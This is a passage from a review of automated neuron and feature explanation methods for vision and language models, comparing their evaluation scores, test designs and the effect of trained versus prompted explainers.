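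All the scores are low, partly because careless ratings lower the score of even a perfect description. Some neurons are also hard to describe in one phrase, such as a ResNet-50 neuron that fires on both trains and invertebrates. The transformer had several much clearer neurons, including one for mountain goats, whose descriptions scored above 0.5.

### Generated pictures

CoSy, which tests a description by generating pictures of it, also ranks MILAN last. Kopf and colleagues compared MILAN with CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on 50 neurons from a late layer of each of six networks. MILAN's average AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. CLIP-Dissect's ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 and INVERT's from 0.73 to 0.96. On ResNet-50, pictures generated from MILAN's descriptions activated the neurons slightly less than ordinary photographs did.

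INVERT had the highest AUC on four of the six networks and tied with CLIP-Dissect on a fifth. But INVERT chooses its labels to maximise AUC, and CoSy and INVERT share several authors. On the mean activation difference, which INVERT doesn't optimise, CLIP-Dissect led on five of the six.

MILAN was at a disadvantage here partly because image generators have trouble with its abstract descriptions. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT also had the benefit of class names, which Kopf and colleagues added to CLIP-Dissect's word list and which INVERT uses as labels. Class names help in late layers because many neurons there respond to something close to a class.

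Training-free methods can also score poorly. In a further test on several layers of ResNet-18, Kopf and colleagues included FALCON, a training-free method that uses CLIP to find words that fit cropped exemplars. It scored near chance, as MILAN did.

### Using descriptions to find neurons

Another way to compare explainers is to use their descriptions for a task. For each class in several other datasets, Bai and colleagues found the ResNet-50 neuron whose description was closest to the class name, then used that neuron's activation to detect the class. *Beyond Top Activations* repeated the test with more methods. The score is again AUC, this time for separating pictures of the class from all the others.

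| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN (first study) | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Describe-and-Dissect (first study) | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Describe-and-Dissect (repeat) | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| INVERT (repeat) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| CLIP-Dissect (repeat) | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Linear Explanations (repeat) | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

Describe-and-Dissect's scores barely changed between the two studies, so it is reasonable to compare MILAN with the methods in the repeat study. This test ranks the methods in nearly the same order as correlation did, although it does not use correlation or rely on SigLIP to assess pictures. But the top three methods score almost the same on CIFAR-100, and finding a neuron by its class name again favours methods that produce short nouns.

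Oikarinen and Weng ran a similar test of CLIP-Dissect. For each picture, they found the hidden neuron that contributed most to ResNet-50's decision and guessed the picture's class from that neuron's description alone. They were right 10.3 per cent of the time with CLIP-Dissect's descriptions, 3.4 per cent with Network Dissection's and 2.3 per cent with MILAN's, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Bai and colleagues think MILAN does badly on tasks like these because its descriptions are too generic to distinguish one neuron from another.

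### Why the language-model methods fell back

Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA both use large language models and can write far richer descriptions than a one-word method, but neither beat the simpler methods. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) suggest two reasons for this in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, the preprint of the correlation study.

One problem with some description methods is that they concentrate on the inputs that activate a neuron most, so their descriptions are too specific. For example, a neuron might fire strongly on huskies in snow and weakly on every other dog. "Huskies in snow" fits the ten pictures with the strongest activations perfectly but misses all the weak activations. "Dogs" describes those ten pictures less exactly but may match the neuron's activations better across the whole dataset. Linear Explanations is designed to find such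 a concept by predicting the activation on every picture.

This explains Linear Explanations' lead better than it explains CLIP-Dissect's recovery. CLIP-Dissect also uses only the hundred pictures that activate a neuron most strongly, so a focus on strong activations can't by itself explain why it caught up with Describe-and-Dissect.

The other suggested reason is that methods with several language-model steps are inconsistent. They produce excellent descriptions for some neurons and poor ones for others, which lowers their average. MAIA's results support this. Its "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" was the best description of one ResNet-50 neuron, but MAIA sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity". On its first run, it gave no description for about 10 of the 100 ResNet-50 neurons and about 20 of the 100 in the transformer, so the researchers had to rerun it on those.

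Describe-and-Dissect's score may also reflect a change of language model. To save money, the researchers replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They justified this by pointing out that an older Llama model had matched GPT-4 Turbo in Bai and colleagues' tests, but that evidence comes from only 26 output neurons. Crowd workers also aren't experts, so they may judge simple descriptions more reliably than complex ones, which would favour single-word descriptions.

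Each method tends to score best on the measure closest to what it optimises. Describe-and-Dissect bases its descriptions on the images that activate a neuron most strongly, and it does best when people rate descriptions against those images. INVERT maximises AUC and mostly scores best on it, and Linear Explanations maximises correlation and scores best on it. Correlation still deserves more weight than the other measures, because it passed the missing labels and extra labels tests that recall and AUC failed.

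### SigLIP on both sides

Linear Explanations has a further advantage in the automatic screening, because it builds its descriptions from concept labels supplied by SigLIP, which also did the scoring. If SigLIP mislabels pictures of sand as snow, a description based on that error will look accurate when SigLIP scores it.

The human study reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With SigLIP's prior, Linear Explanations beats CLIP-Dissect by a statistically significant margin on both networks. With the same prior for every picture, it still leads, but not significantly (p = 0.06 on ResNet-50 and 0.43 on the transformer). The test treated the two sets of scores as independent samples, although both methods described the same neurons. Comparing the scores neuron by neuron might have given a clearer answer.

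The version of Linear Explanations that uses class labels provides another check, because it is built without SigLIP. In the screening, it scored well above CLIP-Dissect on the transformer (0.270 against 0.185) but slightly below it on ResNet-50. So the method can do well without SigLIP, though not on every network.

When Oikarinen and Weng allowed Linear Explanations to give longer descriptions, with several concepts per neuron, the SigLIP version's correlation on ResNet-50 rose to 0.377 and the class-label version's to 0.292, compared with 0.187 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.092 for MILAN. A SigLIP model again scored the descriptions, but the SigLIP version also came first when a CLIP model scored them.

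The evidence for its first place also comes largely from one research group, at UC San Diego, which built CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect and Linear Explanations and ran the tests of output neurons, the crowd ratings and the correlation study. The group did publish results that lowered the ranking of its own Describe-and-Dissect. MILAN's low position has better support, since Kopf and colleagues, a different group, also found it far behind CLIP-Dissect.

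### One trained explainer from 2022

We can't tell from these results whether training an explainer helps, because MILAN is the only trained explainer in any of the comparisons and it differs from its competitors in much more than its training on neurons. Its small text generator learned to write from the annotations alone, while CLIP, SigLIP, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o learned from vastly more data. MILAN's lower accuracy could be due entirely to its lack of comparable pretraining.

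DeViL gave the same annotations to a pretrained language model, but none of these studies included it. The training-free methods have kept improving. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* gives a vision-language model an empty picture, adds an SAE feature to the internal state of its vision encoder, and asks the model what it sees. Larger language models consistently gave better explanations, whereas a trained explainer from 2022 has had no such upgrades.

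MILAN's correlation scores are also limited because people never judged its descriptions on this measure; the automatic screening had already removed MILAN. For the other methods, the human study's results broadly matched the screening's, so MILAN would probably have done poorly in the human study too.

MILAN's score of 0.019 on the transformer deserves little weight. MILAN needs a grid of activations that shows where in the picture a neuron fired, but these transformer neurons give a single number. The researchers therefore filled a grid with that number, which they acknowledge is not how such methods are meant to work. On ResNet-50, where MILAN received proper grids, it still scored only 0.092, about half of CLIP-Dissect's score.

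The correlation study also tested only late layers, where neurons tend to respond to objects and animals. MILAN's annotators often described edges, colours and textures, so it might do better on early layers. It did badly on early layers in CoSy too, but that may be partly because the image generator had to draw its abstract descriptions.

In the MAIA researchers' test with four dog breeds, however, MILAN, the small trained model, beat GPT-4V when GPT-4V replaced it and worked from fixed exemplars. Of the tests in these studies, this one comes closest to giving a trained and an untrained model the same evidence.

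### The missing experiment

To find out whether training helps, researchers would need to compare a modern vision-language model with a fine-tuned copy of itself. Both would describe the same neurons, using the same exemplars, tools and number of attempts. The neurons should come from early and late layers of networks that supplied no training examples. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports similar work on language models, in which general models fine-tuned to describe SAE features could then describe new ones.

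The choice of training examples would matter because MILAN's annotators saw only the 15 pictures that activated each neuron most strongly. A model fine-tuned on their descriptions would learn to concentrate on strong activations, which is the suspected fault of Describe-and-Dissect. A second copy could instead be trained with a reward for descriptions that correlate with the neuron's activations on all pictures. If only this copy beat the original model, the first copy's failure would be due to the annotations, not to training itself. The original model should also get a few worked examples in its prompt, because otherwise the fine-tuned copies might win just by having learned what a description should look like.

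People should do the final scoring, with the same prior for every picture, because a model that supplied the training reward would favour descriptions that exploit its own mistakes. The study could be fairly small. With 100 ResNet-50 neurons per method, the standard error of an average correlation is about 0.01. With around 200, a difference of 0.02 between two versions would be twice its standard error, and fewer might be enough if the analysis compared the versions neuron by neuron. At the $2.16 per description that the published study paid, rating both versions' descriptions of 200 neurons would cost about $860.

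## Language models: prompting a general model to explain a neuron

Chat models are better suited to explaining neurons in language models than neurons in vision networks, because they can read the text exemplars directly. The prompt can contain the exact words on which a neuron fired, along with its activation on each. For vision networks, Describe-and-Dissect first had to turn pictures into captions, which lost information.

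### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

In May 2023, OpenAI applied this idea to a whole language model, GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. The explainer was GPT-4, with its weights unchanged.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) builds on this pipeline and describes how it works. The OpenAI researchers ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they took the five excerpts with the highest activations. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the researchers set negative activations to zero and rescaled the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10. If a neuron's highest activation was 4.0, for example, an activation of 2.0 became a 5. The prompt contained a few worked examples and then the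 excerpts, with one token per line and its number beside it. GPT-4 replied with a short explanation.

GPT-4 also served as the simulator, whose predictions on new excerpts gave each explanation its correlation score.

Most of the scores were low. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the OpenAI data, gives the average as 0.15. Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one per cent, had an explanation scoring 0.8 or more. OpenAI calls most of these neurons "not very interesting", and Lee and colleagues found most of them in the early layers. Scores were lower in deeper layers and larger target networks. Cammarata, who started the work, now says the project found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

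OpenAI also paid contractors to write explanations, which scored higher than GPT-4's but still low, so a weak explainer can't be the only reason for the low scores. Many of the neurons may have had no short description, or the simulator may have been unable to apply a good one. GPT-4's explanations were typically too broad.

As one remedy, the researchers asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its explanation, measured the neuron's activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the explanation to fit. For example, if the first explanation is "names of US states" but the neuron doesn't fire on sentences about Utah or Texas, GPT-4 can narrow the explanation to "Colorado". These revisions raised the scores, as did using a larger model as the explainer.

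A high score still didn't guarantee a correct explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) took each explanation to mean that the neuron fires on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. By that standard, even the explanations that GPT-4 had scored highest had high error rates.

OpenAI had a stricter test of its own, which Atkinson and Feucht describe. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions inside the target network, then measures how much the network's output changes:

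ablation score = 1 − D(predicted activations) / D(average activation)

D is the average change in the network's next-token probabilities. The denominator comes from fixing the neuron at its average activation everywhere, which removes all the information it carries. If fixing the neuron changes the output by 0.010 and using the predicted activations instead changes it by 0.004, the score is 1 − 0.004/0.010 = 0.6. The test took a lot of computation, so OpenAI mostly relied on correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

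### Better prompts

OpenAI's token-by-token list is hard to read and makes the prompt about four times as long as the excerpts alone. Lee and colleagues tried four other formats. "Highlight" shows the excerpt as ordinary text with square brackets around the most active tokens, as in "He moved to Denver, [Colorado]". "Summary" leaves the text unmarked and lists the most active tokens after it. The other two combine these formats, and one also adds the activation values.

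The scores below are average correlations for randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons. Five members of the research team rated the explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced which. They rated explanations only for neurons that OpenAI's method had explained fairly well.

| Format | Tokens per prompt | Score, GPT-3.5 | Score, GPT-4 | Rating, GPT-3.5 | Rating, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
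| OpenAI's list | 2,338 | 0.096 | 0.121 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Summary | 959 | 0.125 | 0.124 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Highlight | 886 | 0.113 | 0.124 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Highlight and summary | 1,032 | 0.124 | 0.119 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
| The same with activation values | 1,360 | 0.109 | 0.122 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

The prompt format greatly affected GPT-3.5's scores but made little difference to GPT-4's. With the summary prompt, GPT-3.5 scored as well as GPT-4 did with any prompt, although the two models described different random samples of neurons. A score of about 0.12 seems to have been close to the limit for this set-up, whichever model wrote the explanations. The simulator, which was a version of GPT-3.5 throughout, may be partly responsible for that limit.

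### Which excerpts to show

OpenAI found that the top five excerpts worked best. Adding more didn't help much, and including tokens with weaker activations lowered the score.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, from EleutherAI, reached a different conclusion using more than 500 SAE features. It compared three ways of choosing excerpts: only the strongest, a random sample of all excerpts that activate the feature, and an even sample across levels of activation. Explanations based on the strongest excerpts got the lowest average scores on detection and fuzzing. They were concise and good at ruling out texts that don't activate the feature, but they missed many of the weaker activations. The other two methods covered the weaker activations better, but sometimes produced explanations too broad to mean much.

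The two groups disagree at least partly because they used different tests. OpenAI's scoring relied heavily on top excerpts, which favours explanations written from top excerpts. EleutherAI tested each explanation on 100 activating excerpts, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. EleutherAI's researchers note that showing the explainer a wider sample of excerpts would have had no measured benefit if they had scored only the strongest activations. The best choice of excerpts may therefore depend on the user's purpose, and someone who cares mainly about when a neuron fires strongly can reasonably show the explainer only the top ones.

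Their prompt resembles the highlight format, with the active tokens marked in the text and their strengths listed afterwards. Each excerpt is only 32 tokens long, which was enough for most features, but the researchers expect this length to hide patterns that depend on longer text. Asking the explainer to reason step by step took much more compute and didn't clearly improve the results.

Larger explainers scored higher, but the improvement leveled off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly higher than the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B, and both did about as well as a human. The researchers had developed their prompts on Llama, which may have lowered Claude's score.

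The explanations range from precise to nearly uninformative. The explanation "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. One that begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts" scored 0.68 and 0.56.

With the same pipeline, ordinary neurons scored far below SAE features and only slightly above the features of an SAE with random weights. Neurons scored higher when the researchers kept only the most active ones at each token, but still well below SAE features.

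### Several descriptions for one neuron

NeuronScope (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) produces a separate description for each use of a neuron, to avoid the vague descriptions that polysemantic neurons tend to get. GPT-4o first writes broad explanations from the exemplars, then splits them into single conditions, each of the form "This neuron activates when ...". An embedding model and a clustering algorithm group conditions with similar meanings, and the condition nearest the centre of each group becomes a draft description. GPT-4o then revises each draft for up to five rounds. In each round, it uses the earlier versions and their scores to write eight candidates, and the highest-scoring one goes forward.

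Liu and colleagues tested this on the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three language models. The table shows their results averaged over the four layers.

| Target network | Descriptions per neuron | Correlation before revision | Correlation after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

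Revision raised scores in every layer of every network. But the score in the last column is the same kind of score that revision is designed to raise, so some of the gain may come from wording that suits the simulator. Each description is also revised to fit its own group of texts, so a good score on one group doesn't show how well the descriptions together predict the neuron's activations on all texts.

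NeuronScope also relies on some training. It leaves GPT-4o's weights unchanged but, like the pipeline of Choi and colleagues, uses a fine-tuned simulator to choose among the candidate descriptions. NeuronScope's simulator is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

NeuronScope's published examples raise doubts about whether its descriptions always match separate uses of a neuron. For one Llama neuron, the method of Choi and colleagues had returned a long description that listed eight university towns (Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Cookeville, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono) and noted that the text often mentions a university nearby. NeuronScope's three descriptions were the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions or events, and any town in the world. These describe one idea at three levels of breadth, and the older description gives a reader a better idea of what the neuron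 responds to.

The splitting can also lose information. For another neuron, the first of the three initial explanations was about words such as "Calculate" and "Compute". None of the six final descriptions mentions calculation, and two of them are about the start of a comment in computer code. The clustering step may have discarded calculation because its group was too small, whether or not the neuron responds to it.

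### Agents that run experiments

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at the company Goodfire went further and had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer's neurons in such a model are divided into many groups called experts, and the network uses only a few experts for each token.

They attribute the descriptions to agents that run experiments, and their summary of the method mentions no model trained to write them, so the explainer appears to be training-free. *automating interpretability with agents 2* shows how a similar agent can work on SAE features. The agent collects strong and weaker examples, forms a hypothesis, and writes texts that should and shouldn't activate the feature. It also changes the feature's activation to see how the output changes, then scores its explanation and revises it.

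Tigges and colleagues concentrate on strong activations, those above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This leaves out about 94 per cent of each neuron's activations. They argue that the weak ones matter little to the network. When they silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in each pass through the network, its loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) rose by only 2.9 per cent.

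They tested the descriptions in three main ways.

In the detection test, a judge model used a neuron's description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the passages where the neuron fired were mixed with random text. If half the passages were random, guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time.

This test is fairly easy because random text rarely reveals that a description is too broad. Suppose a neuron fires only on "Colorado" and an agent describes it as "names of US states". In a test with 100 firing passages and 100 random ones, perhaps three random passages would mention another state. The judge would get those three wrong but still be right on 197 of the 200 passages, or 98.5 per cent.

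A description can also be too narrow and still pass. Tigges and colleagues describe a real Colorado neuron with a rare second use, "Tornado". If only two of the 100 passages where it fired were about tornadoes, a judge using a description that left them out would give just two fewer correct answers.

The second test, simulation, is closer to OpenAI's ablation score. Removing a neuron makes the network worse at predicting text, and the researchers measured how much of that damage they could undo by replacing the neuron's activations with ones simulated from the description alone. The simulated activations undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone.

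That percentage is a share of the most damage a simulation could undo, which is less than the total. For example, if removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and a simulation could undo at most 0.008 of that, recovering 73 per cent of the 0.008 would undo 0.0058, or 58 per cent of the total. The result also applies only where the neuron is strongly active. It is still impressive, because the simulator had to identify the right tokens and roughly the right activation strengths. Given a vague description like "names of US states", the simulator would put activations on the wrong words and might do further damage.

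In the third test, texts written from the description made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A wrong description would be very unlikely to produce such texts. As Atkinson and Feucht explain, an earlier method, SASC, also wrote texts from a description and measured how much they raised the activation. But SASC compared them with ordinary text, not with the highest activation in a huge corpus. The third test does little to show whether a description is complete, because a text full of "Colorado" could exceed the corpus maximum without revealing the neuron's second use.

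### How far the Goodfire results extend

Ignoring weak activations may be harder to justify in other networks. inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the sparsity figures come from one model. To stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss, that model had to keep 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 per cent, at each token. It also kept all of its shared expert, a group of neurons that is always in use. In Google's Gemma 3 family, which doesn't use experts, the smallest model had to keep 37.9 per cent of its neurons and the largest 21.5 per cent. Descriptions based only on the strongest activations would probably leave out more of what the Gemma models use.

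The choice of texts matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the Goodfire team used and suggests trying harder ones, including gibberish, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and patterns that the network can learn only from the prompt itself. OpenAI similarly warned in 2023 that its own explanations describe correlations, so even one with a high score could fail badly on unusual text.

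### Why the results improved

At first sight, explainers improved enormously between 2023 and 2026. But the two sets of results differ in almost every respect.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Tigges and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target network | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
| Explainer | GPT-4, given five excerpts | Agents running experiments |
| Focus | Positive activations | Strong activations, positive and negative |
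| Results | Average correlation of 0.15 | 95% detection accuracy; 73% of restorable damage recovered |

The same description can have a high detection accuracy and a low correlation. Suppose the neuron from earlier, which fires on full stops in legal documents, is described as "legal documents". The test has ten legal passages and ten random ones, each 64 tokens long, and each legal passage has three full stops. On detection, a judge would classify all 20 passages correctly. But a simulator would mark all 640 tokens in the legal passages as active when only 30 of them are. The correlation would be about 0.15, the same as OpenAI's average.

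The measures also often disagree about real descriptions, though less neatly. Across 600 SAE features, the EleutherAI researchers found a rank correlation of 0.44 between detection and simulation scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features in the same order. The correlation with simulation was 0.70 for fuzzing, which, like simulation, tests a description on particular tokens.

Easier tests can account for much of the contrast between 0.15 and 95 per cent, but they less easily explain the simulation result. Either the descriptions got better or the neurons' behaviour, as Goodfire defined it, was easier to describe.

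The evidence is fairly weak that a more capable model writes much better explanations from fixed excerpts. In tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4 did no better than a well-prompted GPT-3.5 on simulation scores, and only slightly better in human ratings and on made-up neurons with known correct descriptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was little better than Llama 3.1 70B in EleutherAI's tests. Letting the explainer test and revise its guesses seems to help more. It raised OpenAI's scores and added 0.05 to 0.10 to NeuronScope's. The Goodfire agents probably benefited too, since they could run their own experiments.

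Changing what the explainer has to describe can have a much larger effect. OpenAI also looked for directions in activation space, rather than single neurons, that GPT-4 could explain. The researchers started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched the simulator's predictions, and repeated these steps. In layer 10, directions found this way scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favors the directions because the researchers chose them to score well, but it still shows that GPT-4 could write accurate explanations in 2023 when there was something simple to explain.

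Newer networks may also have neurons that are easier to describe. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent were easy to interpret after changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function, taking positive and negative activations separately. He warns that this figure depends on how many weak activations one counts. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

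Newer networks are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the EleutherAI researchers also studied networks released in 2024 and still found neurons barely more interpretable than random features. However, they tested across the full range of activations, and their neuron scores rose when they kept only the most active neurons. This fits Goodfire's finding that descriptions are more precise where a neuron fires more strongly. The focus on strong activations therefore probably explains a good part of the improvement, but it is still unclear how much the agents contributed. Researchers could measure what the agents' experiments add by giving a current model a single 2023-style prompt for the same Qwen neurons and putting its descriptions through the same three tests.

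## Language models: explainers trained for the job

Some researchers have trained models to read exemplars and describe them better than a prompted model does. Others have trained models to describe an SAE feature from its vector, a list of several thousand numbers, without reading any exemplars. Both kinds of explainer learned from descriptions written by other language models, whereas MILAN learned from descriptions written by people.

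### Learning from the best of fifty

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce trained an explainer that reads exemplars. They first had an unmodified GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To get different candidates, they varied the worked example in the prompt and the number of exemplars, from 10 to 20. Their simulator scored each candidate on new texts, and they kept the highest-scoring one for each neuron.

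They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to write the winning description directly from the exemplars. After this training, the model should need far fewer attempts to produce a good description that it previously found once in 50.

The researchers had to train the simulator first. A simulator learns best from accurate descriptions, but they needed a simulator to tell which descriptions were accurate. They therefore trained a rough version on randomly chosen candidate descriptions, used it to find the best candidates for another 2,000 neurons, and trained the final simulator on those.

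The tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote the published descriptions of every neuron. It made 25 attempts each for positive and negative activations, and the simulator was again used to choose the best. Choi and colleagues later made the 8-billion-parameter explainer by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the finished descriptions of 8,000 neurons. It scored slightly higher than the tuned GPT-4o-mini, but they published GPT-4o-mini's descriptions because they could run it faster. Transluce has also released the weights of the smaller explainer.

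### What the tuning gained

More attempts help any explainer, though by less and less. Choi and colleagues found that the average score of the best of k descriptions closely follows a power law, which levels off towards a ceiling:

S(k) = S_max − c / k^p

S_max is the score that unlimited attempts would approach, and c and p are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of k shrinks the gap to S_max by the same factor. If one doubling cuts a gap of 0.10 to 0.08, for example, the next cuts it to 0.064.

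The tuned GPT-4o-mini's best descriptions scored higher than the untuned model's. The untuned model would need about 150 attempts to match what the tuned model scored with 50, though this estimate extrapolates well beyond the data, since the researchers sampled at most 50 descriptions per neuron. Even so, the comparison isolates the effect of training unusually well, because the two versions started as the same model and described the same neurons, and the same procedure picked their best descriptions. It is also the only comparison of a trained and an untrained explainer in this group of studies that concerns neurons, as the later ones all concern SAE features.

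Choi and colleagues used the same simulator to choose the training descriptions and score the results, so some of the gain may come from wording that suits the simulator. They warn that a fine-tuned simulator can learn links between words and activations that would make no sense to a person. They therefore repeated the scoring for their comparison with human descriptions, using a general model without this fine-tuning. The table shows average correlations on 100 neurons.

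| Simulator | Tuned GPT-4o-mini | Human expert | Neurons on which the model scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 |
| Unmodified Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 |

The model still beats the expert with the second simulator (p = 0.02), but by less. The researchers chose the expert, a member of their team, for having the highest scores among four people who had tried the task. The expert saw the same exemplars as the model and could revise descriptions after checking the simulator's score. However, the expert wrote about three descriptions per neuron and the model wrote 25, and only the best one from each counted. With equal numbers of attempts, the expert might have done as well.

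The scores are also a poor measure of whether a description is too broad. The simulator graded each description on the neuron's 20 strongest new texts and only five random ones. This mix favours broad descriptions, as OpenAI's did. Choi and colleagues recommend a score based on precision, because they found that people who used the descriptions needed to know when a neuron would *not* fire. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content.

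### Putting a vector into a prompt

A language model turns each token of its input into a vector before the first layer. The layers then add to this vector one after another, and the running total is called the residual stream. An SAE trained on the residual stream stores each feature as a direction in the same space. Researchers can therefore put a feature's vector into a prompt where a word's vector would normally go, and ask the model what the "word" means.

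An unmodified model can sometimes answer questions about a vector inserted into it. SelfIE, a method from 2024, relies on this, but its answers depend heavily on the vector's length, so users have to try several.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* describes a model trained for the task. The researchers took SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B, inserted each feature's vector into questions about what the feature means, and fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to reply with the feature's existing label. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website where prompted language models have described SAE features from their exemplars. The trained explainer is never given exemplars, but it depends on them indirectly because the labels it learned from summarise them.

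SAEExplainer has the same kind of input, although its training, described below, uses the target network's activations as well. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, add the feature's vector to the residual stream after the second layer, at a placeholder in the prompt:

h′ = h + (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) · v

Here h is the explainer's own vector at the placeholder, v is the feature's vector, and ‖ ‖ stands for length. The fraction scales v to the same length as h. If h has length 50 and v has length 2, v is multiplied by 25.

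Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, use a similar sum at the last four tokens of a fixed prompt, but make the added vector only a fifth as long as the model's own vector. They inject it at the layer on which the SAE was trained and fine-tune only the layers above, so the meaning of the SAE's directions stays the same. The strength made little difference between a tenth of the model's own length and the full length, with 51 to 54 per cent of descriptions agreeing with the reference labels. At a hundredth, agreement fell to 19 per cent, presumably because the feature was then too faint.

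*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) introduces an even lighter form of task-specific training. The language model stays frozen, and only a small adapter learns from pairs of vectors and labels. The adapter transforms each vector before it is injected into the model.

None of these projects shows that injection works for neurons. In early experiments for *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, explainers had trouble with vectors taken from parts of the network other than the residual stream. A neuron does have one vector in the residual stream, the one it adds when it fires. But that vector represents the neuron's effect, which may differ from what makes it fire. (Anthropic's natural language autoencoders also work from vectors, but not from those of single neurons.)

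### Features the explainer has not seen

To be useful, an explainer has to describe features that were not in its training set. The self-explaining Llama was tested on 1,550 such features, 50 from each of 31 layers. A language model rated how similar the Llama's descriptions were to the Neuronpedia labels, from 0 to 100, and a simulator measured how well the descriptions predicted the features' activations.

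| Source of the description | Similarity to the label | Correlation with activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 0.451 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmodified (SelfIE, best of five lengths) | 40.1 | 0.364 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 0.337 |
| The feature's own Neuronpedia label | 100 | 0.433 |

Training clearly helps, since the unmodified model scores lower on both measures even with five attempts. The third row shows that the trained model does not just repeat the label of the closest training feature. It also shows a weakness of the similarity measure, because copied labels are more similar to the right label than the unmodified model's descriptions are, yet predict the activations less well. Part of the trained model's large lead in similarity may therefore come from having learned how Neuronpedia labels are usually worded.

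The last row compares the trained explainer with prompted models that read exemplars, because those models wrote its training labels. The trained Llama scores only 0.018 higher, but it is surprising that a model can beat its training labels at all.

Meng and colleagues trained explainers on three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 models and tested them on held-out features, judging each description only on whether it agreed with the feature's label. They used three test sets. The first has 1,000 features whose labels passed a quality filter, and the second has 1,000 whose labels passed a stricter one. The third has 200 features that also passed the stricter filter but come from the start of the SAE's list, where the most important features tend to be in this type of SAE. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, had the following results.

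| Training labels | Ordinary filter | Strict filter | Strict filter, start of list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 1,500 labels. Perhaps the model could already represent the concept and mainly had to learn what the unfamiliar vector in its prompt was for. But the gap between the unmodified and trained models probably overstates the value of training, because the unmodified Gemma got one attempt at one strength, whereas the unmodified Llama got five.

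Agreement also rose with model size. With 12,000 labels and each model's best layer, agreement on the ordinary set was 20 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter model, 33 per cent for the 4-billion one and 48 per cent for the 27-billion one. It was usually lower in later layers. In the 27-billion model, it fell from 48 per cent at layer 16 to 25 per cent at layer 53, where few layers remain to turn the vector into words.

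These percentages apply only to features with a clear pattern and a good label. The judging was lenient in accepting descriptions that were broader or narrower than the label, so "animals" would count as agreeing with "dogs". But if the explainer found a correct description where the label was wrong, the judge would normally count it as a failure.

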